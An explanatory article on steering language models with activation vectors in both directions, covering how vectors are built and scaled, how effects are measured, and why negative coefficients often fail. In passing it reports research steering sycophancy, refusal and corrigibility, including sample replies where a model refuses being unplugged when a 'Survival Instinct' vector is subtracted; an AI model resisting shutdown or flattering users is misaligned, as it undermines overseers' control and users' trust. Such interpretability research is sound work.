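# Steering a language model both ways along one activation direction, and where this fails

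## How a steering vector is built and applied with either sign

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. The model's trained weights stay the same. Steering vectors can make a model more flattering, quicker to refuse, or angrier. Multiplying a vector by a negative coefficient subtracts it instead, and the hope is that this has the reverse effect, such as less flattery, fewer refusals, or a calmer tone. In two-way or bidirectional steering, researchers use one vector with positive coefficients to promote a concept and with negative coefficients to promote its opposite, or at least suppress it.

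In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2, a chat model from that year, that people should eat nothing but dessert, and asked for its opinion. When they added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model praised the idea. When they subtracted the same vector, it rejected the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. These two replies were picked for display, so they illustrate the intended effect but are weak evidence that the method works.

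### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest Llama 2 has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Each part reads a token's vector and adds its result to that vector rather than overwriting it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written h below.

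After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. Such a score is a logit. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

If only two tokens were possible and their logits were 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 7 and 5 would give the same probabilities, which depend only on the difference between the logits.

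Steering relies on the additive design of the residual stream. A vector added to the stream at layer 13 is part of the input to every later layer, and it can affect the logits both directly and through what those layers compute from it.

### Building the vector

The usual recipe is the difference of means. The researcher collects positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which do not. The model processes each one while a program records the activation at a chosen layer and token. The steering vector v is the mean positive activation minus the mean negative activation:

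v = μ₊ − μ₋

Where the examples come in pairs, one can also subtract within each pair and then average. The result is identical, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) sets out. Here is an invented case with activations of two numbers instead of thousands:

| Pair | Positive | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, −1) |
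| 3 | (5, 0) | (1, −1) | (4, 1) |
| Mean | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |

The second number varies from pair to pair, perhaps with the subject of the question, and averaging cancels this variation. The first number differs consistently between positives and negatives, so that difference remains after averaging. The steering vector is (3, 0), and the steering direction is the line along which only the first number changes.

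One reason to prefer the mean difference is that, of all fixed vectors, it brings negative activations closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows this by minimising E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², where E is the average over pairs. The gradient with respect to v is −2E(h₊ − h₋ − v), which is zero exactly when v is the mean difference. In the table, adding (3, 0) to the three negatives gives (4, 1), (4, 3) and (4, −1). None of these matches its partner, though the errors average to zero. Im and Li also note that the mean is best over the whole set but may not be best for a single example. Their theorem concerns distances between activations and does not establish what the model writes once an activation has moved.

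The method produces a vector whatever the researcher puts in the negative set. Panickssery and colleagues used answers that display the opposite behaviour, whereas *Selective Steering* (2026) defines the negative set as prompts in which the feature is absent. In both cases, researchers customarily speak of a positive and a negative pole.

Swapping the two sets turns v into −v, so which side counts as positive is a convention, but it can mislead. Panickssery and colleagues have a vector named "Survival Instinct", yet under their scoring instructions, answers that accept being switched off get the highest score. In the sample replies they print, the model agrees to be unplugged when this vector is added and refuses when it is subtracted.

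### Applying it

During generation, a few lines of code intercept the activation at the chosen layer and replace it:

h → h + αv

The number α is the coefficient, which papers also call the multiplier, factor or strength. Its sign determines which pole the activation moves towards, and its size determines how far. At α = 0 the model behaves as usual, which gives the baseline. For example, if the steering vector is (3, 0) and the activation is (2, 5), a coefficient of 1 moves the activation to (5, 5), a coefficient of −1 moves it to (−1, 5), and a coefficient of 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 5). Steering changes only the activation's projection, its position along the steering direction, which is the inner product of h with v scaled to length one.

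A coefficient of 1 means different things in different papers. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a vision-language model with a vector for fear. At the relevant layers, the activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, and the vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. If one unit of the coefficient α stands for the vector at its natural length, it equals the observed gap between frightening and neutral scenes. If one unit stands for the full length of an activation, the push is roughly seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the study expected it to produce degenerate text. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does scale to activation length, but it sets the coefficient to a preset fraction or multiple, c, of the average length of the negative activations.

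*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) makes such choices comparable by reporting the length of the added vector αv divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. For the fear vector at its natural length, this ratio is about one seventh at α = 1. Dividing by activation length also matters within a single model, because activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

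In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described Activation Addition, which builds a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The procedure pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's, position by position. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient, usually below 15 in magnitude, and adds the result to the activations near the beginning of the user's prompt. The rest of the forward pass runs as normal. The user has to choose the layer and the coefficient by trial and error, and the middle layers tended to work best.

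Turner and colleagues supposed that a model represents something like love versus hate as a direction that stays roughly the same across a broad class of inputs. If so, one pair of words is enough to find it, provided the contrast is clean. But two prompts differ in more than the intended respect, and a single pair gives no way to average out the other differences. Panickssery and colleagues judged the single-pair technique inconsistent across behaviours and sensitive to the prompt.

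Panickssery and colleagues' method, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over hundreds of pairs: 290 for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and up to 1,000 for sycophancy and hallucination. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question written twice, differing only in the answer letter at the end. One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The positive version ends with the letter for "yes" and the negative version with the letter for "no". The program records the activation at that letter. When the researchers let the model continue after a given letter, it typically went on to justify that answer, which suggests that a single letter can stand for a behaviour.

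To choose where to add the vector, "Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tests every layer on 50 held-out questions, multiplying the vector by 1 and by −1. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The paper scales the vectors for different behaviours to the same length and adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, so that it affects each token the model writes.

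The method has changed little since. Raj applies it to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and chooses the layer by adding the best effect from a positive coefficient to the best effect from a negative one, so the choice takes both directions into account. The chosen layers were between 11 and 16 of 32 in three of the models and between 17 and 19 of 28 in the fourth, Qwen2.5, so a layer number does not carry over from one model to another.

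### Two ways to measure the effect

One common measure uses multiple-choice questions. The prompt stops where the answer letter should come, and the experimenter records the logits of the letters for the positive and negative answers. Their difference, m = z₊ − z₋, shows which answer the model favours. A softmax over the two options gives the positive answer a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), which is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.88 at m = 2 and 0.12 at m = −2. Raj scores behaviour this way. *Where to Steer* (2026) extends the idea to whole answers by summing the log-probabilities of the tokens in a positive response and subtracting the same sum for a negative one. Each extra token lowers the sum, so answers of unequal length are awkward to compare.

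In the other measure, the model writes freely and a second language model grades the text. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 grade on a scale from 0 to 10, with written instructions for each behaviour. Raj used a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a scale from 0 to 4, and did not tell it which replies came from a steered model. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes judged free text as the standard setting for steering and uses answer letters as a check that needs no judge.

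The same vector can lower sycophancy on multiple-choice questions and raise it in free text. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector at a coefficient of 1 lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer letter from 0.69 to 0.62 but raised GPT-4's rating of sycophancy in free text from 0.58 to 1.26.

Part of the explanation may be that a vector built from answer letters can encode the letters as well as the meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that tracks meaning should favour whichever letter now carries the intended label. Under all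 five reassignments, the vectors favoured the old letters more. The shift towards the old letters was between 3.00 and 4.13 on a log-likelihood scale, compared with 4.63 under the original lettering, while the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. When they extracted the vector at the end of the scenario, before any answer options had appeared, the effect of the letters almost disappeared. On another dataset of social judgements, Social Chemistry 101, however, the vectors followed meaning more than letters.

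Alternating whether A or B is the positive answer should remove much of the problem, since each letter then enters the average with both signs, but letter scores and free-text scores would still not be equivalent. A letter score comes from a single next-token distribution, and because its softmax covers only the two letters, it doesn't show when both were unlikely. Free text runs to hundreds of steered tokens, each affecting the next, and the model can hedge, lecture or change the subject. Gao and colleagues also re-tested the published Llama 2 vectors. The refusal vector produced a large gain on answer letters but no detectable rise in free-text refusals, while the sycophancy vector showed the reverse pattern.

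Judge models can also make errors, since their scores can depend on how the instructions are worded. Gao and colleagues compared their panel of three judge models with human scores on 180 replies and found a correlation of 0.93, which supports using that panel for those behaviours. Raj made no such comparison. When comparing signs, it is best to treat a result on answer letters as applying only to answer letters until free-text results agree.

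### The case for steering both ways

Im and Li give a short argument for using negative coefficients. Adding the vector shifts negative activations towards positive ones, so subtracting an effective vector should steer towards the negative examples. This inference is plausible, but it assumes a good deal and needs seven premises when written out in full.

1. The two concepts are opposite ends of one dimension in the model's activations.
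2. A fixed shift along that dimension carries an activation from one end to the other.
3. The model's output follows the activation's position along the direction.
4. Shifts of equal size and opposite sign have opposite effects of similar size.
5. This holds for each input, and not merely for the average over many inputs.
6. A direction that separates positive from negative examples also drives the behaviour, and with the same sign.
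7. The rest of the model's behaviour stays intact.

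## What lies at the negative end of the direction

Premise 1 requires the two concepts to sit at opposite ends of one dimension, with neutral text somewhere between them, so that moving away from one concept means moving towards the other. A steering vector does not establish this, since any two sets of text will produce one.

### Opposite, absence or random text

If the positive concept is love, the negative set could contain hateful text, neutral text in which love doesn't come up, or random text of the kind the model trained on. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) describe the negative prompt as an "opposing or neutral counterpart", without distinguishing the two.

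The choice matters even in a made-up model whose activations have only two numbers. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for loving text, (−1, 3) for hateful text and (0, 0) for neutral text. Random text contains a little of everything, so suppose its average is (1, 1).

With neutral negatives, the vector is (3, 1) − (0, 0) = (3, 1). Subtracting it from a neutral activation gives (−3, −1). The cosine between this result and hate, (−1, 3), measures how closely their directions match. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The inner product here is 3 − 3 = 0, so the cosine is 0, and the activation has moved away from love without moving towards hate.

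When the negative examples are hateful, the vector is (3, 1) − (−1, 3) = (4, −2), and subtracting it from neutral gives (−4, 2). Its inner product with hate is now 4 + 6 = 10, and the lengths are √20 and √10, so the cosine is about 0.71.

| Negative examples | Vector | Neutral text after subtraction | Cosine with hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | 0 |
| Hateful | (4, −2) | (−4, 2) | 0.71 |
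| Random | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0.32 |

The effect of subtracting a love vector therefore depends on the negative set used to build it. If the starting point is loving text instead, each subtraction lands on the average of that vector's negative set, which may be neutral, hateful or random. The vector built against hate, (4, −2), is also less accurate when added. Adding it to neutral text lands at a point whose cosine with love is only 0.71, whereas adding (3, 1) lands exactly on love.

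Premise 1 would hold if hateful text averaged (−3, −1), or any other point directly opposite love. The vector from neutral text to love would then be parallel to the vector from hateful text to love. A researcher with a set of neutral prompts can check this by taking the cosine between love minus neutral and hate minus neutral. If the premise holds, the cosine should be close to −1. In the invented example it is 0.

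### Binary concepts and counterfactual pairs

The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode high-level concepts as directions in their activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. They found that a substantial share of the papers assume the hypothesis to justify tools such as steering vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

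Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give the version closest to premise 1 in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as something one can change in isolation, and consider only concepts with two values. Words that differ only in that value, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", form a counterfactual pair. The model has a vector γ for each token, and the token's logit is the inner product of γ with the last layer's activation h. A concept has a linear representation if the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on are all positive multiples of one vector. The multiples must be positive because the two values are ordered, as in male⇒female, and reversing the order reverses the sign.

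For such a concept, subtracting the direction has a clear meaning. The logit of "queen" minus the logit of "king" is h · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). Let λ be a vector that has a positive inner product with γ(queen) − γ(king). Adding cλ to h changes the logit difference by c times that inner product, so a positive c raises the logit of "queen" relative to that of "king", and a negative c lowers it. Park and colleagues prove this for every real c. They also prove that, with the right λ, the shift does not affect any concept that can vary independently, such as whether the word is English or French.

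"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using pairs of words that differ in one concept. It compared each pair's difference with the average direction of the other pairs. For every concept except thing⇒part, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words did. The paper also tested pushing the activation for "Long live the" in the female direction. Before the push, the most likely next word was "king". Under the strongest push, it was "queen", and "king" had left the top five. All these pushes had positive coefficients, so the support for negative coefficients comes from the theorem rather than from these experiments.

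Moving away from one value of a concept means moving towards a specific other value only if the concept has exactly two values. Their list of concepts includes English⇒French, French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, so a model can move away from French towards English, German or Spanish, and each of these is a different direction.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give a reason for training to produce such directions. In their simplified account of text, each token corresponds to a list of hidden binary variables, and the context fixes some of them. If the context fixes a variable at 1, the model has to make every token with a 0 there very improbable, whatever its other variables. Every counterfactual pair therefore gives the same two-class classification problem. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, settles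 on the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin, so the differences within pairs become parallel.

However, that account assumes the two values. Jiang and colleagues describe a variable as marking whether a concept is present, and their example is positive versus negative sentiment. But text without positive sentiment may be neutral. The proof holds whether 0 means the concept's opposite or its absence, so it doesn't show which of these 0 represents in a trained model.

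The theory also does not cover most steering experiments. Lee and colleagues point out that both sets of proofs apply only to the last layer, while researchers usually steer in the middle ones. The theory is also restricted to single-word pairs, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness with them. Nguyen and Leng give the example "The earth is flat", which is untrue although no single token makes it so. They add that the pair "king" and "queen" could stand for male and female, for words beginning with k and q, or for neighbouring playing cards.

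One approach defines a binary concept as a unit vector and estimates it from the activation differences between contrasting prompts. Truthfulness counts as a binary concept under this definition. But the negative of a unit vector is also a unit vector, so the definition gives every concept an opposite, whether or not the model represents one.

Even when a concept has two obvious values, a model may encode a different contrast. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that read the model's activations could tell black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "my disc" and "your disc", relative to the player whose turn it was, accuracy reached 99%.

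### Concepts without an opposite

Some concepts, such as animal, have no opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts by distinguishing binary contrasts from binary features. A binary contrast has two named values, such as mammal⇒bird, while a binary feature, such as animal, is either present or absent.

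Under one definition, adding a feature's vector must make the feature more likely without favouring some of its members over others. For instance, pushing towards animals should not favour dogs over cats. It follows that, with a suitable choice of origin, every animal word has the same positive inner product with the animal vector, and every other word has an inner product of zero. If some animal words had larger values, the push would favour them.

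Words without the animal feature sit at zero along its direction, with no opposite group at a negative value. Suppose that after "I have a" a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.4, "cat" 0.2, "car" 0.3 and "flower" 0.1. Subtracting enough of the animal vector to lower both animal logits by 1.1 divides their probabilities by about three before rescaling. After rescaling, the four probabilities are about 0.22, 0.11, 0.50 and 0.17. The subtraction makes animals less likely, but "car" is still three times as likely as "flower" because that ratio depends only on the context.

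Park and colleagues prove that a contrast is the difference between two feature vectors. Subtracting bird-minus-mammal therefore adds the mammal vector and removes the bird vector, while subtracting the bird vector alone only makes birds less likely. Likewise, if love and hate are two separate features, a vector has hate at its negative end only if it is built from examples of both.

Categories with several values form a shape with one corner for each value. Mammal, bird, reptile and fish give four corners and six possible contrasts, and none of the other three corners is the natural opposite of mammal. Some concepts don't lie on straight lines. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle, where the point opposite Monday would fall between Thursday and Friday.

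To test the theory, Park and colleagues took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated a vector for each category in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using part of the category's vocabulary. They scaled the projections of words onto each vector so that the theory predicts 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. For most noun categories, held-out members had projections near 1 and random words had projections near 0. This pattern vanished when they shuffled the word vectors.

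The result for members is good evidence that these features have directions. The zero for random words is weaker evidence, because the procedure first subtracts the average word vector, which forces the average projection of random words to be about zero. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects more broadly that the right angles and many-cornered shapes (polytopes) in this work appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Lee and colleagues add that random vectors in spaces with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. These objections concern how the vectors relate to each other and do not undermine the distinction between a feature and a contrast.

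### Separable is not the same as consistent

Researchers often show that a concept is linear by training a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary between positive and negative activations. If such a boundary exists, the concept is linearly separable. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes this from two stronger properties. Directional linearity means that changing the concept, and nothing else, always moves the activation along one line. Additive linearity means that the change is the same vector every time, including its length.

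A classifier can separate positives from negatives perfectly even when the steering vector resembles none of the changes it averages. Suppose, as an invented example, that changing the concept moves one activation from (0, 0) to (1, 4) and another from (0, 0) to (1, −4). A classifier with a boundary at 0.5 on the first coordinate makes no errors. But the two changes point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.88. Their mean, the steering vector, is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.24 with either change.

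Sonthalia and colleagues measured how consistently 46 vision encoders, which turn images into vectors, represent changes such as two to three or clean to dirty. They grouped the images by type. Numbers, for example, appeared as handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Because real photographs rarely differ in only one respect, they paired each image with a close match that had the other value of the property. They then compared the direction of each change with the average direction for that change, taken from either the same type of image or another type.

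| Transition | Consistent within an image type | Consistent across image types |
|---|---|---|
| Two → three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Ancient → modern | 100% | 81.7% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the agreement was statistically better than chance, which is a low bar. In one supervised model, clean to dirty carpets passed with an average cosine of just 0.20. The figures may also be worse than a language model's would be, since the word "three" is the same in text about fingers and text about dots. But the study gives a reason to test a vector on material unlike the examples used to build it. A direction for "dirty" built from carpets may have little to do with dirty kitchens, and reversing its sign won't fix that.

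### Unrelated words that subtraction promotes

Subtracting the direction can also promote words unrelated to either pole. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe this in Steerling-8B, a model they trained to use a separate vector for each of thousands of labelled concepts. These vectors are parameters of the model, so poorly chosen negative prompts cannot be the cause.

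Each token v has an alignment a(v) with the concept, which is the inner product of the concept's direction and the token's output vector. Subtracting the concept from the logits with strength s gives:

logit(v) → logit(v) − s · a(v)

Subtracting the direction lowers a token's logit where a(v) is positive, as intended, but raises it where a(v) is negative. Madsen and colleagues found that subtracting the direction for a concept that covers academic and commercial publishing boosted "problem" and "breakpoints". The output vectors of these words happen to point partly the opposite way, though neither word is the opposite of publishing.

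In the idealised theory of Park and colleagues, words outside a concept have an alignment of exactly zero, but they expected real words to scatter around zero. In a large vocabulary, even a little scatter can make some tokens negative enough that subtracting the direction noticeably raises their logits. For example, if the alignments of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens were scattered normally around zero, with a standard deviation of one tenth of the value for members of the concept, the most negative token would be about 4.5 standard deviations below zero. A subtraction that lowered the members' logits by 10 would then raise that token's logit by about 4.5. Which tokens become most likely as the coefficient grows further depends on their starting logits.

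Madsen and colleagues' solution is a gate that replaces a(v) with zero whenever it is negative:

logit(v) → logit(v) − s · max(0, a(v))

Suppose s is 2 and the alignments are 1.5 for "journal", 0 for "table" and −1 for "breakpoints". Plain subtraction changes the three logits by −3, 0 and +2, which multiplies the odds of "breakpoints" relative to "table" by 7.4. With the gate, the changes are −3, 0 and 0, so "journal" still drops and the relative odds of the other two stay the same.

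The gate protects only this last step. Steerling-8B combines it with an ordinary negative push on the activations in earlier layers, which can still make anti-aligned tokens more likely. For positive pushes, Madsen and colleagues set the strength so that the largest rise in any token's logit equals a chosen target. This doesn't limit the largest rise under a negative push, which depends on the most anti-aligned token. The gate suits a concept with no opposite, but it means that one operation can no longer both amplify and suppress a concept by changing sign.

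### Length, format and other accidental contrasts

The two poles can also differ in unintended ways. According to *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026), positive prompts often differ from negative ones in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. Averaging does not remove a difference that recurs in every pair, as with the answer letters that Gao and colleagues studied.

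Suppose the first number of an activation tracks flattery and the second tracks length. If flattering replies average (3, 20) and plain replies average (1, 12), the steering vector is the difference between the averages, (2, 8). Its cosine with the flattery axis is 0.24, so it is mostly a length vector. Adding it would make replies longer, and subtracting it would make them shorter. A judge might well rate the shorter replies as less flattering, so steering would appear to work in both directions.

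Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this for single words. A word like "bank" has no natural pair of contrasting responses, so they borrowed a format from the guessing game Hangman. In the positive prompt, the model has to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account", which suggest "bank". In the negative prompt, the clues are "money, finance, bonds, reserve", which suggest "treasury". Because the lists share a format and two clues, the difference between them should come mainly from what separates a bank from a treasury.

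For each pair of words, the researchers generated 500 pairs of lists and filtered them down to about 130. They discarded lists that gave the answer away or differed in length by more than two tokens, and pairs that GPT-4o rejected in a second check. They also removed near-duplicates and pairs of words whose lists a linear classifier could not tell apart using the model's activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge scored the shift towards the target word from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.28 for sentences that already suggested the target, 0.66 for sentences that suggested the contrasting word, and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. The text for unrelated sentences became hardly less predictable, which the researchers took as a sign of little damage.

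A simpler vector, the difference between the two words' input embeddings, scored 0.43 on the sentences that suggested the target and did far more damage. But this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of matching, because the simpler vector came from a different part of the model, and Wang and colleagues applied it at the layer and strength they had tuned for their own vector.

The experiments used only positive coefficients, but their design shows how arbitrary the negative end can be. The word "bank" is contrasted with five other words (treasury, lender, brokerage, exchange and fund), and each contrast gives a vector with the same positive pole. If subtraction worked as hoped, subtracting these vectors would steer the model toward five different meanings.

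### What mean-centring corrects

The average activation of the positive examples makes a poor steering vector on its own, because a model's activations tend to share a large offset from zero that is unrelated to the concept. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write this average as roughly αf + b, where f is the concept's direction and b is the shared offset. The average over ordinary training text is roughly b. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves roughly αf, so a researcher doesn't need to name an opposite.

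If we add an offset of (0, 50) to the earlier example, loving text averages (3, 51) and hateful text averages (−1, 53). The cosine between these averages is 0.997, so they would be almost identical as steering vectors. Subtracting the offset restores (3, 1) and (−1, 3). Subtracting the hateful average from the loving one also removes the offset, because both contain it. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why such contrasts work.

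The offset was clear in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Jorgensen and colleagues built vectors from fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and listed the tokens closest to each. Without centring, the five closest tokens were the same for all three genres, and included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the closest tokens included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, and "victorious" and "triumph" for sports. On six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, centring raised the accuracy of steered GPT-J from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer. Most of the gain came from two of the tasks, and centring did not help at every layer.

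Mean-centring removes what the target examples share with text in general, but not accidental features of the target set. Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write their loving texts, so a vector built from them could also contain that model's style. The negative end of a mean-centred vector corresponds to ordinary text, with whatever mixture of love, hate and everything else the sample contained, rather than to a particular concept. Jorgensen and colleagues used these vectors in the positive direction. To make GPT-2 less toxic, they added a vector for loving or non-toxic text rather than subtracting one for toxic text.

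## How far a fixed shift moves an activation

Premise 2 is that a fixed shift along the dimension moves an activation from one end to the other. If the two concepts sit at opposite ends, as premise 1 requires, we can use geometry to work out where the shift leaves each activation before considering what the model writes.

### One distance for every starting point

Write ‖v‖ for the steering vector's length and u = v / ‖v‖ for its unit vector, so that an activation's projection is p = h · u. Since v · u = ‖v‖, steering changes the projection to

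(h + αv) · u = p + α‖v‖

The starting point appears only in p, so a given coefficient moves every activation the same distance along the direction.

Suppose, in an invented case, that negative examples have an average projection of −2 and positive examples +2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The difference of means then has length 4. At α = 1, adding it moves a typical negative input from −2 to +2, as premise 2 requires. But it also moves an input already at +2 to +6, four standard deviations beyond the positive mean, where the researcher had almost no examples. Subtraction has the same problem, since it moves a typical positive input from +2 to −2 but an input already at −2 to −6.

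Many of the prompts that people steer belong to neither group. If the model's ordinary activation on a prompt has a projection of 0, coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 move it to the two group means, at +2 and −2. If the activation starts at +1, the same coefficients move it to +3 and −1, one standard deviation past the positive mean and one short of the negative mean. Reaching the means exactly would take coefficients of 0.25 and −0.75. The two signs can therefore have unequal effects because the baseline is off-centre, and a researcher can check for this by measuring the baseline's projection before choosing coefficients.

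### Equal shifts turn an activation by unequal angles

Equal and opposite shifts along the steering direction also change an activation's angle to that direction by different amounts. For example, if the steering direction lies along the first axis, the activation h = (3, 4) has length 5, so its cosine with that direction is 3/5.

| Shift | Activation | Cosine with the axis | Angle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
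| −6 | (−3, 4) | −0.60 | 127° | 5.0 |
| 0 | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 53° | 5.0 |
| +6 | (9, 4) | 0.91 | 24° | 9.8 |

Adding 6 turns the activation by 29°, while subtracting 6 turns it by 74°. Subtracting only about 2.5 would turn it by 29°. The cosine cannot exceed 1, so an activation that already leans towards the positive pole can turn only a little further that way. If it leaned towards the negative pole, adding would turn it more than subtracting. The two turns are equal only when the activation is at a right angle to the steering direction.

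The length, which papers call the norm, also changes unequally:

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h · v) + α²‖v‖²

The last term is the same for both signs, but the middle term changes sign with α. In the example, addition gives a squared length of 25 + 36 + 36 = 97, or a length of 9.8, and subtraction gives 25 − 36 + 36 = 25, which leaves the length at 5.

The angle matters because later layers do not read the raw activation. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 all apply a step called RMSNorm before each attention part and each feed-forward network. RMSNorm divides the activation by its root mean square and then multiplies each number by a trained weight:

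RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of components, g is the vector of weights, and ⊙ means multiplication component by component. Doubling h also doubles RMS(h), so the layer's input doesn't change.

With all weights at 1, RMSNorm turns the original activation (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). The next layer receives (1.29, 0.57) after addition and (−0.85, 1.13) after subtraction. Although the two shifts were the same size, addition raises the first number by 0.44 and subtraction lowers it by 1.70. Addition also halves the second number, even though the steering vector is zero in that position. A large shift thus shrinks the rest of the activation, which is one way it can damage the text.

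Even with normalisation, a longer activation is harder for later layers to redirect. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream but adds its output to the raw stream. If steering has doubled the stream's length, an addition of the usual size turns it only about half as far.

### Why a coefficient does not transfer between layers and models

The same shift turns a long activation less than a short one. Adding 6 to the first coordinate of (3, 4) raised its cosine from 0.60 to 0.91, but the same addition to (30, 40) gives (36, 40) and raises the cosine only from 0.60 to 0.67. Activations grow from layer to layer, and Vu and Nguyen measured steep growth in Qwen2.5-7B, so a coefficient that works at one layer may do almost nothing at a later one.

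Raj's ratio of shift length to typical activation length corrects for this at the level of a whole layer. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, make the correction for each token separately:

h → h + α‖h‖u

Their coefficient is a fraction of the activation's own length, and they use one set of values for three models. If the activation starts with cosine c, its new cosine is

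(c + α) / √(1 + 2αc + α²)

This formula no longer includes the activation's length, so a given coefficient has the same effect on the angle at any layer of any model if c is the same. Coefficients of equal size and opposite sign still change the angle by different amounts. With c = 0.6, coefficients of 1.2 and −1.2 again give cosines of 0.91 and −0.60.

How much is gained by scaling each token, rather than each layer, depends on how much lengths vary within the layer. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured activations at the last token of questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In four models, the standard deviation of their lengths was only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. But Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found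 much more variation in Gemma, and in every model once they included all the tokens of a prompt. They measured it three quarters of the way through each model, averaged over ten kinds of text:

| Tokens measured | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 7.2% | 8.0% | 52.7% |
| Whole prompt | 478.8% | 140.0% | 99.6% |
| Generated text | 11.0% | 12.5% | 21.1% |

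The very large figures for whole prompts come mainly from the first token, whose activation in Llama and Qwen can be disproportionately long. A fixed shift barely changes that activation's direction, while a shift scaled to the activation's length turns it as far as any other activation with the same cosine with the steering direction. For generated tokens in Llama and Qwen, using one constant shift size per layer should work nearly as well as scaling the shift for each token, but the difference matters more in Gemma.

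Aparin and Gaintseva also solve the problem backwards. To give an activation a chosen cosine γ with the steering direction, one adds a multiple of u equal to

‖h‖ · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

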